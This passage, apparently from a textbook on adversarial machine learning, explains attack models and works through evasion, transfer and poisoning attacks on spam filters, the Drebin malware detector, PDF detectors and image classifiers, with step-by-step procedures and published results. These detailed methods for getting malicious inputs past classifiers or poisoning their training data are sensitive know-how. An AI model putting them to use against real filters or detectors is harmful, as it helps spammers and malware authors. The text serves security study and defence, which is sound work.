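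The designer also has to consider how much protection secrecy provides. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) notes that many online services do not disclose their algorithms, but an attacker can develop an attack on a surrogate, and it may also work on the real classifier. In the image experiments of Suciu and colleagues, poisoning attacks planned on a different network architecture succeeded in 65% and 67% of cases, compared with 70% when the attacker had full knowledge, so keeping the architecture secret would have provided little protection.

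### Separating what the attacker knows from what he can change

To find out which secrets and restrictions matter, Suciu and colleagues describe attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: the set of features that the attacker knows, which they call readable.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that he uses to plan the attack, which may differ from the real one.
- Instances: the labelled training examples that he has.
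- Leverage: the set of features that he can modify, which they call writable.

An attacker may be able to read features that he cannot change. One of Suciu and colleagues' test cases is a program that uses tweets and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker preparing such an exploit can read the severity score in a database but cannot change it, though he can post as many tweets as his accounts allow. Only 6% of the poisoning attacks on this program succeeded, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to the features that do not come from Twitter. In another test case, a predictor of data breaches, the success rate was 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker had less leverage.

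An attacker can also change a feature without knowing it exists. If the toy filter secretly counted links as well as words, a spammer who added links would still change the link count. Changing one feature can also change another. For example, someone who posts tweets to change how often a word occurs raises the total number of tweets, which may be a feature too.

The scheme of Biggio and colleagues already lists known features under knowledge and changeable features under capability, so the separation was not entirely new. Suciu and colleagues went further by weakening the attacker along one dimension at a time and measuring the effect. They first tested a well-known evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. With full knowledge, 80% of the attacks worked. In two further tests, they hid the outer strip of each image from the attacker. This would have left him overconfident, because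 67% and 86% of the attacks worked on his own surrogate but only 3% and 7% worked on the real classifier.

FAIL has no dimension for the goal or for feedback. Suciu and colleagues treat these separately, as constraints on what counts as success, which defences the attack must evade, and how many samples or queries the attacker can use. FAIL is therefore best used to refine the knowledge and capability items of an attack model.

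### A completed attack model for a malware detector

The most complete of their test cases concerns Drebin, a published detector of malicious Android apps. An attacker has written a malicious app and wants the detector to accept it. He does not modify this app. Instead he releases other, harmless apps and waits for them to enter Drebin's training data. Arranged by the items of Biggio and colleagues' scheme, the white-box version looks like this:

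| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | A linear classifier with 545,333 yes/no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code |
| Goal | Have one chosen malicious app accepted as benign, with little effect on the detector's other decisions |
| Measure of the goal | The share of attempts that succeed, and the detector's performance after the attack divided by its performance before |
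| Training data | Known |
| Features | Known |
| Learning algorithm | Known |
| Parameters | Known |
| Feedback | None |
| Influence | Causative, through training data only |
| Class proportions | Slightly more benign apps |
| Samples | Up to 425 new apps, or 0.5% of the training set; no control over existing apps or over any labels |
| Changes to features | About ten features of the malicious app added to each harmless app; none removed |
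| Strategy | Take benign apps that resemble the malicious one, add some of its features to each, and continue until a test classifier accepts the malicious app or the limit is reached |

The goal has two parts because an attack that ruins the detector would attract attention. The class proportions follow from the item on samples, because the attacker wants all his new apps to count as benign.

The attacker cannot ensure that his poisoned apps will be labelled benign. Drebin takes its labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and treats an app as malicious if at least two of ten selected programs flag it. To test whether the attacker can rely on a benign label, Suciu and colleagues built real apps of the kind the attack needs and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of those made from apps that VirusTotal still considered benign, 89% kept the benign label,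 so the assumption was mostly sound.

The limit of 425 apps is harder to justify. Suciu and colleagues say there must be some limit because poisoned samples take effort to make and too many would arouse suspicion. But these reasons do not explain why the limit should be 425 rather than 200 or 1,000. Half of the 1,717 simulated attacks succeeded, and most of the others failed because they reached the limit, so a different limit could have changed the success rate considerably.

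Once the form exists, the designer can change one entry and repeat the test:

| Change to the white-box attacker | Success on the attacker's own classifier | Success on Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows only 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows only 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Plans the attack with a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Has only a tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% |
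| Can change only features from the app's manifest, a file that describes the app | 32% | 32% |

Hiding the features protected this detector far more than hiding the algorithm did. Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features are the most promising defence for a linear classifier of this kind. The experiment supports that conclusion as long as the features stay secret. But Drebin's features are public, and Suciu and colleagues allow that an attacker may find substitutes even for a product's undisclosed features. Restricting what the attacker can change seems safer because it does not depend on his ignorance. The restricted attacker in the last row of the table succeeds less often even though he knows everything.

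### Items that published attack models leave out

Many published attacks do not come with a form of this kind. Suciu and colleagues checked whether the papers on nine earlier attacks stated the attacker's limits on the four FAIL dimensions. Five did not state which features the attacker could change, and four did not state which ones the attacker knew. Several of these were attacks on image classifiers that require the attacker to know and control every pixel. That assumption may be fair for someone who uploads a digital picture, but it is clearly wrong for someone who puts a sticker on a road sign. Readers can only notice this difference if the paper states the assumption.

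Oliynyk and colleagues collected 47 papers on extracting, or stealing, image classifiers, where the attacker trains a substitute on the classifier's outputs. Only a small fraction of the papers stated an attack model explicitly, and some of those did not follow it in their experiments. For most papers, Oliynyk and colleagues had to reconstruct the attack model from the experimental set-up.

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 attacks by three kinds of attacker knowledge. The attacker's data can come from the same distribution as the training data, the same subject area, an unrelated area, or no real source. The classifier's answers can be labels, probabilities, or explanations that show which parts of an image mattered. The attacker's substitute model can have the same architecture as the original or a different one. These options give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 settings. The most popular setting has at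 most 11 papers, and a quarter of the settings have none. Since Oliynyk and colleagues hold that a comparison is fair only within a setting, most of the 47 attacks cannot be fairly compared with each other.

Even this sorting required some guesswork, because researchers use terms inconsistently. If half of a dataset trains the original classifier and the other half trains the substitute, some researchers would say that the attacker has the original data, and others that he only has data from the same area. The term "data-free" is even less clear. In some papers it means that the attacker never uses real images. In others he uses them to train an image generator, then trains the substitute on the generator's output. Despite the label, this second attacker needs real images just as much as one who sends them to the classifier directly.

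Pretraining can also give the attacker knowledge that is easy to overlook. A substitute often starts from a network already trained on a large public collection of images, which gives the attacker a head start if that collection resembles the original classifier's training data. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the substitute started this way or from scratch, and only 7 state it for the original classifier. In the remaining papers, readers can't tell how much of the attack's success came from the method and how much from the head start.

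The attacker's goal is similarly hard to compare across papers, because a "stolen" classifier can be one that gives correct answers or one that gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If a copy of the toy filter delivers "Are you free at noon?", which the original wrongly blocks, the copy is more accurate than the original but less faithful to it. Oliynyk and colleagues found no measure that all 47 papers report. Some papers also test how often inputs that fool the substitute fool the original as well. In the twelve papers that gave details of this test, the largest change allowed to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes make success easier, so the resulting percentages are hard to compare.

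Most papers report an attacker's query budget as the largest number of queries in their experiments, which is a limit the researchers chose, not the number the attack needs. The attack may have reached its final performance long before that limit, so a generous limit can make an efficient attack seem to need more queries than it does.

The rule that only attacks in the same setting are comparable is somewhat too strict. If two attacks have the same target, measure and number of queries, and the attacker who knows less does better, his method is better, because an attacker who knows more could ignore the extra knowledge and use the same method. If the attacker who knows more does better, the reason may be his method or his information. Readers can make even the first comparison only if both papers state what the attacker knows. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore ask authors to specify the attacker's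 data, his knowledge of the architecture, any pre-trained networks, the answers he receives and his query budget, ideally including the queries he uses to check his substitute.

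## Working out the best evasion attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The attack model makes finding the best attack an optimisation problem. The designer can solve it by hand if the filter is linear and the attacker is fully informed. It becomes harder when the attacker can make some changes more easily than others, when the attacker cannot see the weights, or when the classifier is not linear.

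### A linear filter and a fixed number of changes

Take the spam filter attacker of Biggio and colleagues, who knows every word, every weight and the threshold, and who can add or misspell up to *n* words in each email. A lower score makes an email look more legitimate, so he looks for the modified email *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of word *i*, and *xᵢ* and *x′ᵢ* are its feature values, 1 or 0, in the original and the modified email. The second sum counts the changed words.

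Biggio and colleagues solve the problem with a greedy procedure, which makes the most useful remaining change at every step:

1. Sort the words by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
2. Go down the list. If a word has a positive weight and is in the email, misspell it. If it has a negative weight and is missing, add it. Otherwise skip it.
3. Stop after *n* changes or at the end of the list.

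For the toy filter and an email with all five spam words, the procedure runs as follows:

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Misspell "prize" | 1.7 |
| Misspell "free" | 0.2 |
| Add "meeting" | −0.9 |
| Add "report" | −1.7 |

Three is the smallest number of changes that gets the email delivered. The greedy procedure finds the best attack here because every change uses the same share of the budget and lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer changes.

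An attacker with a budget of four also adds "report", although the email would get through without it. The extra change protects him against small adjustments to the filter. If the designer lowers the threshold to −1, she blocks the email with three changes but not the one with four. Biggio and colleagues ran this attack on the TREC 2007 email collection with increasing values of *n*.

### When changes have different costs

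Counting words treats all changes alike, but misspelling the name of the product probably hurts an advertisement more than adding "meeting" at the bottom. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues therefore gave every change its own cost. Their attacker does not try to push the score as low as possible. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email delivered:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total reduction in score ≥ gap

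The gap is the distance between the email's score and the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The attacker uses it only if it costs less than he gains from a delivered email, and otherwise he sends the email unchanged.

Their target was a naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent of each other within each class. The logarithm of the odds that an email is spam is then a sum with one term per word, so the filter is linear, like the toy filter.

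The greedy procedure may not find the cheapest attack when changes have different costs. Suppose that misspelling "prize" costs the spammer 6 units in lost sales, misspelling "free" costs 4, and any other change costs 1. The three changes in the table above then cost 11 units. He could instead choose the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. He would add "meeting", "report" and "thanks", misspell "click" and finally misspell "free", for 8 units. This is still not the cheapest attack, because he no longer needs "thanks" once he has misspelled "free". Without "thanks", the email scores −0.2 and the attack costs 7 units. If a delivered email earns him only 5 units, he should not disguise it.

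In general, the attacker has to compare combinations of changes, and their number doubles with every additional word. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Dalvi and colleagues round the score reductions to whole units and fill in a table. The table lists the lowest-cost way to lower the score by each whole number of units up to the gap, first using only the first word, then the first two words, and so on. Each entry is calculated from entries for one word fewer. A filter with 30 words allows over a billion combinations of changes, but if the gap is 38 units, the table has only 1,140 entries.

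They tested the attack on two collections of email. One of them, Ling-Spam, consists of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list received. The attacker gained 20 units from each delivered spam email, and there were three versions of what he could do. He could add words at 1 unit each, add words at 0.1 units per character, or replace words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet at 1 unit each. Dalvi and colleagues also varied the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message, which made it more or less cautious. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails in Ling-Spam got through:

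| Attack | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Up to 20 synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |

With 20 added words, the filter caught no spam and blocked at most two legitimate messages. Synonyms worked less well, probably because most words have only a few. On the other collection, where more than half of the emails were spam, the filter's errors under attack harmed its user more than its correct decisions helped.

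These results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Mail to a linguistics list presumably contains many technical terms that rarely occur in spam, and an attacker who knows the filter's weights can pick the best of them. Paul Graham thought spammers could never get this knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues, who also designed a filter that anticipates the attack, concede that neither side is likely to know the other's parameters exactly, though they think each could make a rough guess.

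### Attacking with queries alone

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead assumed an attacker who can query the classifier. He knows the features but not the weights, and he can send any input to see whether the classifier labels it malicious or legitimate. He starts with one input of each kind and a cost function *a(x)*, which measures how much worse an input *x* serves him than his ideal input, such as the email with the best sales pitch.

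The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of *a(x)* among all inputs that the classifier accepts as legitimate. Lowd and Meek call a class of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an accepted input with this minimal cost using only polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the classifier's description. A class is ACRE *k*-learnable if the algorithm always finds an accepted input whose cost is at most *k* times the minimum. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the classifier, which would be harder.

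Such a search does not work against every classifier. Suppose a classifier accepts only two inputs out of an enormous number, and an attacker starts with the one that is worse for his purposes. Almost every query he makes returns "malicious", so he can find the better input only by luck or by trying everything.

For linear classifiers with continuous features, such as lengths or frequencies, the search works like this:

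1. Start with the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the accepted input. At some point the answer changes, which shows that the last feature changed has a weight other than zero, and whether the weight is positive or negative. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Use that feature as the unit of measurement. Adjust it by repeated halving until the input is almost exactly on the decision boundary, then move the input one unit away from the boundary on the accepted side.
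3. From there, change each of the other features in turn until the answer changes again. If feature A has to move by 1 unit and feature B by 4 units, A has four times the weight of B.
4. Go back to the ideal input and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the classifier accepts the input.

Changing one feature is enough in step 4 because a continuous feature can change by any amount in this model, so the attacker never gains by switching to a less efficient one. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε he chooses. Greater precision takes few extra queries, because the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

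Yes/no features, such as the words of the toy filter, do not allow this fine adjustment. Even finding out whether a feature matters can be intractable. A word with a weight of 0.01 makes a difference only if some combination of other words brings the score within 0.01 of the threshold, and searching for such a combination is again NP-hard. But the attacker can do without this information. If every change has the same cost, he starts from the accepted email and either undoes one difference from his ideal email or replaces two differences with one new one, provided the result still gets through. He repeats this until neither is possible.

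On the toy filter, suppose that the ideal email contains all five spam words and the accepted email contains only "meeting" and "thanks". The spammer sees only whether each test email arrives, not the scores in the last column. One possible search looks like this:

| Step | Remaining differences from the ideal email | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All five spam words missing; "meeting" and "thanks" added | 7 | −2.4 |
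| Put back "prize" and "offer" | "free", "click" and "cash" missing; "meeting" and "thanks" added | 5 | −0.1 |
| Put back "click" and "cash", add "report" | "free" missing; "meeting", "thanks" and "report" added | 4 | −0.2 |
| Put back "free", drop "thanks", remove "prize" | "prize" missing; "meeting" and "report" added | 3 | −0.2 |

The spammer has found an email with three changes, as few as the fully informed attacker needs. In general, Lowd and Meek guarantee only that he makes at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some email got through with fewer than half as many changes as his, at least one of its changes would lower the score more than his two weakest changes together, and he would already have replaced those two with it.

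They tested an optimised version of this search on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. The filters used almost 290,000 features, of which the attacker could use only a list of English words. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list:

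| Attacker's word list | Filter | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
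| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, so the search did much better than its guarantee. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first feature to work with, 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter took fewer word changes to evade because it had more large weights, so a few words made a big difference.

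The attack's main weakness is the number of queries it needs. A polynomial number can still be far too large in practice, and a mail provider would probably notice somebody who sent 261,000 test emails to one account. A spammer could reuse the results across a whole campaign, since words that help one email past a linear filter help other emails too. Lowd and Meek also point out that they designed the search to be easy to analyse, and that an attacker who knows something about email needs far fewer queries. They left open whether what the attacker learns is still useful after the filter is retrained.

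Later work extended the approach beyond linear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues covered convex-inducing classifiers, in which one of the two classes occupies a region without dents or holes. Lowd reports that he and a co-author later obtained results for classifiers whose boundaries consist of several flat pieces. Vorobeychik and Li, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, generalised the reverse-engineering results to classifiers that an algorithm can learn efficiently.

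### Following the gradient on non-linear classifiers

Neural networks and many support vector machines (SVMs) are not convex-inducing. An SVM scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples, and its boundary can be straight or curved depending on how it measures similarity. With a curved boundary, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can't use a fixed list of weights to decide which features to change first.

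Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, attack any classifier whose score *g(x)* varies smoothly with the features. As in the toy filter, the classifier accepts an input as legitimate if the score is below 0. The attacker starts from a malicious input *x⁰* and solves

minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

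The distance *d* measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and *d_max* is his budget. The hat again marks an estimate, used when the attacker does not know the real score. If *x* is a list of words and *d* counts the changed words, this is the word budget problem again.

The attacker solves this problem using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current point. He takes a small step in the opposite direction, recalculates the gradient and takes another step. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same everywhere, but when the boundary is curved the gradient changes from point to point.

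This descent can go wrong. The learning algorithm had no reason to shape the score sensibly in regions without training examples, so the attacker may end up in a place where the score is flat but still above 0. If he is working with an estimate, he may also reach a place where his estimate is below 0 and the real score is not. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples:

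F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over *n* legitimate examples *xᵢ* that the attacker has. The function *k* is largest when *x* is close to *xᵢ* and falls off with distance, at a rate that *h* controls. The sum is therefore large where legitimate examples are dense, and λ determines how much this counts. They call the added term the mimicry component. The complete attack has these steps:

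1. Start at *x⁰*.
2. Calculate the gradient of *F* at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is outside the budget, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until *F* hardly falls any more.

When features are counts or yes/no values, the attacker cannot take small steps and instead makes the allowed change that best matches the direction of descent.

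Biggio and colleagues first demonstrate the attack on handwritten digits. A linear SVM trained on 100 images had to tell "3" from "7", and an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier wanted a "3" to pass as a "7". He could change the image's grey levels by 5,000 in total, about 2.5% of the largest possible change. Without the mimicry component (λ = 0), he quickly got an image that the SVM classified as a "7", although it hardly looked like one. With λ = 10, the mimicry component used up some of the permitted change without helping him evade the classifier. The score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

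Biggio and colleagues' main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because removing objects from a PDF can easily corrupt it. They set each classifier to block 0.5% of the harmless files and measured how many malicious ones got through.

Without the mimicry component (λ = 0), adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack usually added the same keyword, "/Linearized", because its weight was the most useful for evasion. SVMs with curved boundaries took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks seemed much more secure than either, but only because the attack was flawed. The network's score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no useful direction.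 With λ = 500, the mimicry component provided a direction, and the attack evaded the neural networks far more often. Testing only with λ = 0 would therefore have overestimated their security. The mimicry component also made the attack more successful against SVMs with curved boundaries, but less successful against linear SVMs.

### Surrogates and transfer

Biggio and colleagues repeated the PDF attacks with an attacker who did not know the trained classifier or its training data. He knew the features and the type of classifier, collected 100 files of his own and had the target classifier label them. He then trained a surrogate on these files and calculated the attack against it. His success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge, although he had a fifth as many files as the target's designer. He still knew a good deal, including the exact list of keywords, and his files came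 from the same collection. But hiding the weights and the training data from him would have protected the classifier very little.

When an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target, the attack transfers. This can happen because two classifiers that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features. Suppose that a spammer trains his own version of the toy filter:

score = 1.9 prize + 1.7 free + 0.3 click + 0.2 offer + 0.1 cash − 1.0 meeting − 0.7 report − 0.6 thanks − 0.9

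An email with all five spam words scores 3.3 on this surrogate. After the attacker misspells "prize" and "free", it scores −0.3, and he might stop there. But the real filter gives the same email 0.2 and blocks it. If he also adds "meeting", the email scores −1.3 on the surrogate and −0.9 on the real filter, so the attack transfers. An attacker who relies on a surrogate therefore has reason to use the whole budget instead of stopping just past the boundary.

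The PDF attacker queried the target to get his labels. Many later papers assume even less contact. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, studies an attacker who has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack. Query limits cannot stop him, and the target's owner has no test inputs to notice. However, he cannot test the attack on the target before using it.

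### The same problem with images

Adversarial examples for image classifiers come from the same kind of optimisation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write it like this:

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the correct label of the image *x*, and the loss *L* is large when the classifier *f* is wrong. The attacker maximises the loss for the correct label, whereas the spammer minimised the spam score. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the budget. Researchers often use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

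A spammer limited to three word changes uses them on the three most useful words. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can instead change each pixel value by up to ε, however much he changes the others, so he changes them all. Against a linear classifier, the best attack moves each value by the full ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so changes that are individually too small to see can add up to a large shift.

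The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to neural networks. It calculates the gradient once and shifts every input value by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one, like the attack on PDF detectors but without the mimicry component.

### How well attacks transfer now

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers and compared them under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the results of four of these attacks, all using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT is a transformer. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. GRA is a later gradient-based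 method.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate almost every time, but it transferred less well than the simpler FGSM, apparently because its repeated steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. GRA's success rate on the surrogate was two percentage points lower than I-FGSM's, but it fooled ViT six times as often. The best attack on a surrogate is therefore not necessarily the best attack on the target, and a designer who tests her classifier only with I-FGSM would greatly overestimate its safety from transferred attacks.

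Wang and colleagues found that some newer methods did not beat established ones under equal conditions, and they suspect that earlier studies made unfair comparisons. Their success rate can overstate an attack's effect because it counts every image that the target misclassifies, including any that it would have got wrong without an attack. One of their targets, a network trained on adversarial examples as a defence, misclassified 40.0% of the images under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Since the rates barely differed between attacks, many of these errors were probably ones the network would have made anyway.

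*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by using only images that all the surrogates and targets classify correctly before the attack. It also warns that permissive tests can overestimate transfer, since a high success rate may come from the choice of surrogate. Its permissive test, which suits an error-generic attacker, accepts any wrong label with a budget of 16/255. It therefore adds two stricter tests, suited to an error-specific attacker, that require one particular wrong label. One uses the same budget, and the other uses 4/255, which the paper describes as overly strict.

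It is not clear how an attacker should choose a surrogate. One idea is to attack a network that is hard to fool, in the hope that whatever fools it will fool others. *Defense That Attacks* supports this idea in its subtitle, "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers". But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared 68 defended classifiers of small images and concluded that the surrogate's robustness was not correlated with better transfer. The correlation coefficients for its nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so "no consistent correlation" would be more accurate. Both claims could be true if using a defended surrogate helps the attacker but the strength of the defence matters little.

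Designers cannot test their classifiers against every surrogate that an attacker might train. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes using at least three, including at least one that is very similar to the target and at least one that is not. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, but an attacker may still find a surrogate that works better than any of those tested. Unlike attackers, designers can also calculate the attack directly on their own classifiers. The difference between that result and the transfer results estimates how much protection they get from keeping the classifier secret.

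## Working out the best poisoning attack

A poisoning attacker has to predict how the data he supplies will affect the classifier, because it hasn't been trained yet. An evasion attacker works against a trained classifier, so he can calculate or test the effect of each change to his input.

His problem therefore contains the defender's learning problem:

maximise Σ ℓ(y, f\*(x)) over the examples in *D*ᵥ, by choosing *D*ₚ

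where *f*\* is the classifier that minimises Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) over the examples in *D* and *D*ₚ together

Here *D* is the clean training data, *D*ₚ is the poison that the attacker adds within his budget, and *D*ᵥ is a separate set of examples he uses to measure the damage. The second line is the ordinary learning step. It is an optimisation inside the attacker's own, which makes the whole problem a bilevel optimisation. If the attacker wants one particular email blocked, he puts only that email in *D*ᵥ.

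There are far too many possible emails for an attacker to find the best poison by repeatedly trying some, retraining the classifier and measuring the damage. He needs a way to predict the poison's effect without retraining, and whether he has one depends on the learning algorithm. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so he can predict its response by hand, but he needs calculus to do the same for a support vector machine (SVM).

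### How SpamBayes scores words

The spam filter SpamBayes had been downloaded over 700,000 times when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008. The filters BogoFilter and SpamAssassin used much the same learning method, although SpamAssassin combined it with other techniques.

For each word *w*, SpamBayes computes a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate email that does. It is 0 for a word that occurs only in legitimate email, 1 for one that occurs only in spam, and 0.5 for one equally frequent in both.

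A word that has appeared in only one or two emails is weak evidence, so SpamBayes smooths the score:

f(w) = (s x + N(w) P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, *x* is the score of a word never seen before, and *s* determines how many emails it takes to move a word's score away from *x*. To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and uses a statistical test to combine those scores into a number between 0 and 1. By default, a message counts as legitimate if it scores at most 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

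For the user, a legitimate email marked "unsure" is almost as bad as a blocked one. If the mail program puts "unsure" emails in a separate folder, she has to search it. If it leaves them all in the inbox, including the spam, the filter saves her little time.

### An attacker who needs no false labels

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get his emails into the training set, for instance because an organisation retrains the filter every week on all the email its staff receive. He can write any text in the body of an email but has little control over the header. His emails are always labelled as spam when SpamBayes trains on them.

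The last restriction makes the attack more plausible, because the emails really are spam and even a careful labeller will give them the label the attacker wants. An attacker whose emails were learned as legitimate could do more, such as teach the filter to deliver his advertisements, but he would first have to get them mislabelled.

Suppose that the training set contains 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails, which is 1% of the enlarged set. All of them contain both words in this table:

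| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word, before and after | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 0, then 101 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Common | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The attack adds about two percentage points to the share of spam that contains each word. This is enough to make the rare word look like a spam word, because only 0.1% of the legitimate emails contain it. The common word occurs in 10% of the legitimate emails, so it still does not look like a spam word after the attack.

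What happens to a whole email depends on its mix of words. Take three legitimate emails with six words each, and let *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1:

| Words in the email | Message score before | Message score after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rare | 0.00 | 1.00 | Spam |
| Three rare, three common | 0.00 | 0.80 | Unsure |
| Six common | 0.00 | 0.07 | Legitimate |

Paul Graham's argument that the recipient's own vocabulary protects her filter is much weaker against poisoning. Many of the words in that vocabulary are rare in the training set, which makes them the easiest to turn into evidence of spam. The attacker doesn't need to know which words they are if he can include them all.

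### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge as a probability for each word that the victim's next legitimate email will contain it. The attacker wants the attack email that gives this next email the highest expected spam score. This problem is easy to solve for SpamBayes. Adding a word to an attack email changes only that word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so extra words can only help the attacker.

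An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's email should include every possible word in his spam. Since nobody can list them all, he uses a dictionary, and this is called the dictionary attack. An attacker who knows the exact email he wants blocked needs only the words in it, and this is called the focused attack. For example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid blocked can fill his spam with the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues left open the case in between, where the attacker has partial knowledge and must keep his emails short.

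Tests of the dictionary attack used training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on email from the company Enron. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. A simulated attack with every possible word soon made the filter mark all legitimate email as spam.

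That 1% is a share of the messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 204 attack emails, or 2%, they contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original emails together. A filter that excluded 90,000-word emails from its training data would have stopped this version of the attack.

The test of the focused attack used 20 legitimate emails as targets, and the attacker guessed each word of a target with a fixed probability. The inbox held 5,000 emails, and the attacker sent 300, or 6% of that number (the paper gives 16%, apparently by mistake). When he guessed 30% of the words, 60% of the targets lost their "legitimate" label. A well-informed attacker could keep a target out of the inbox 90% of the time, compared with 32% for one who sent 100 emails and guessed half of the words. Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages, but the attack clearly worked with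 only partial knowledge of the target.

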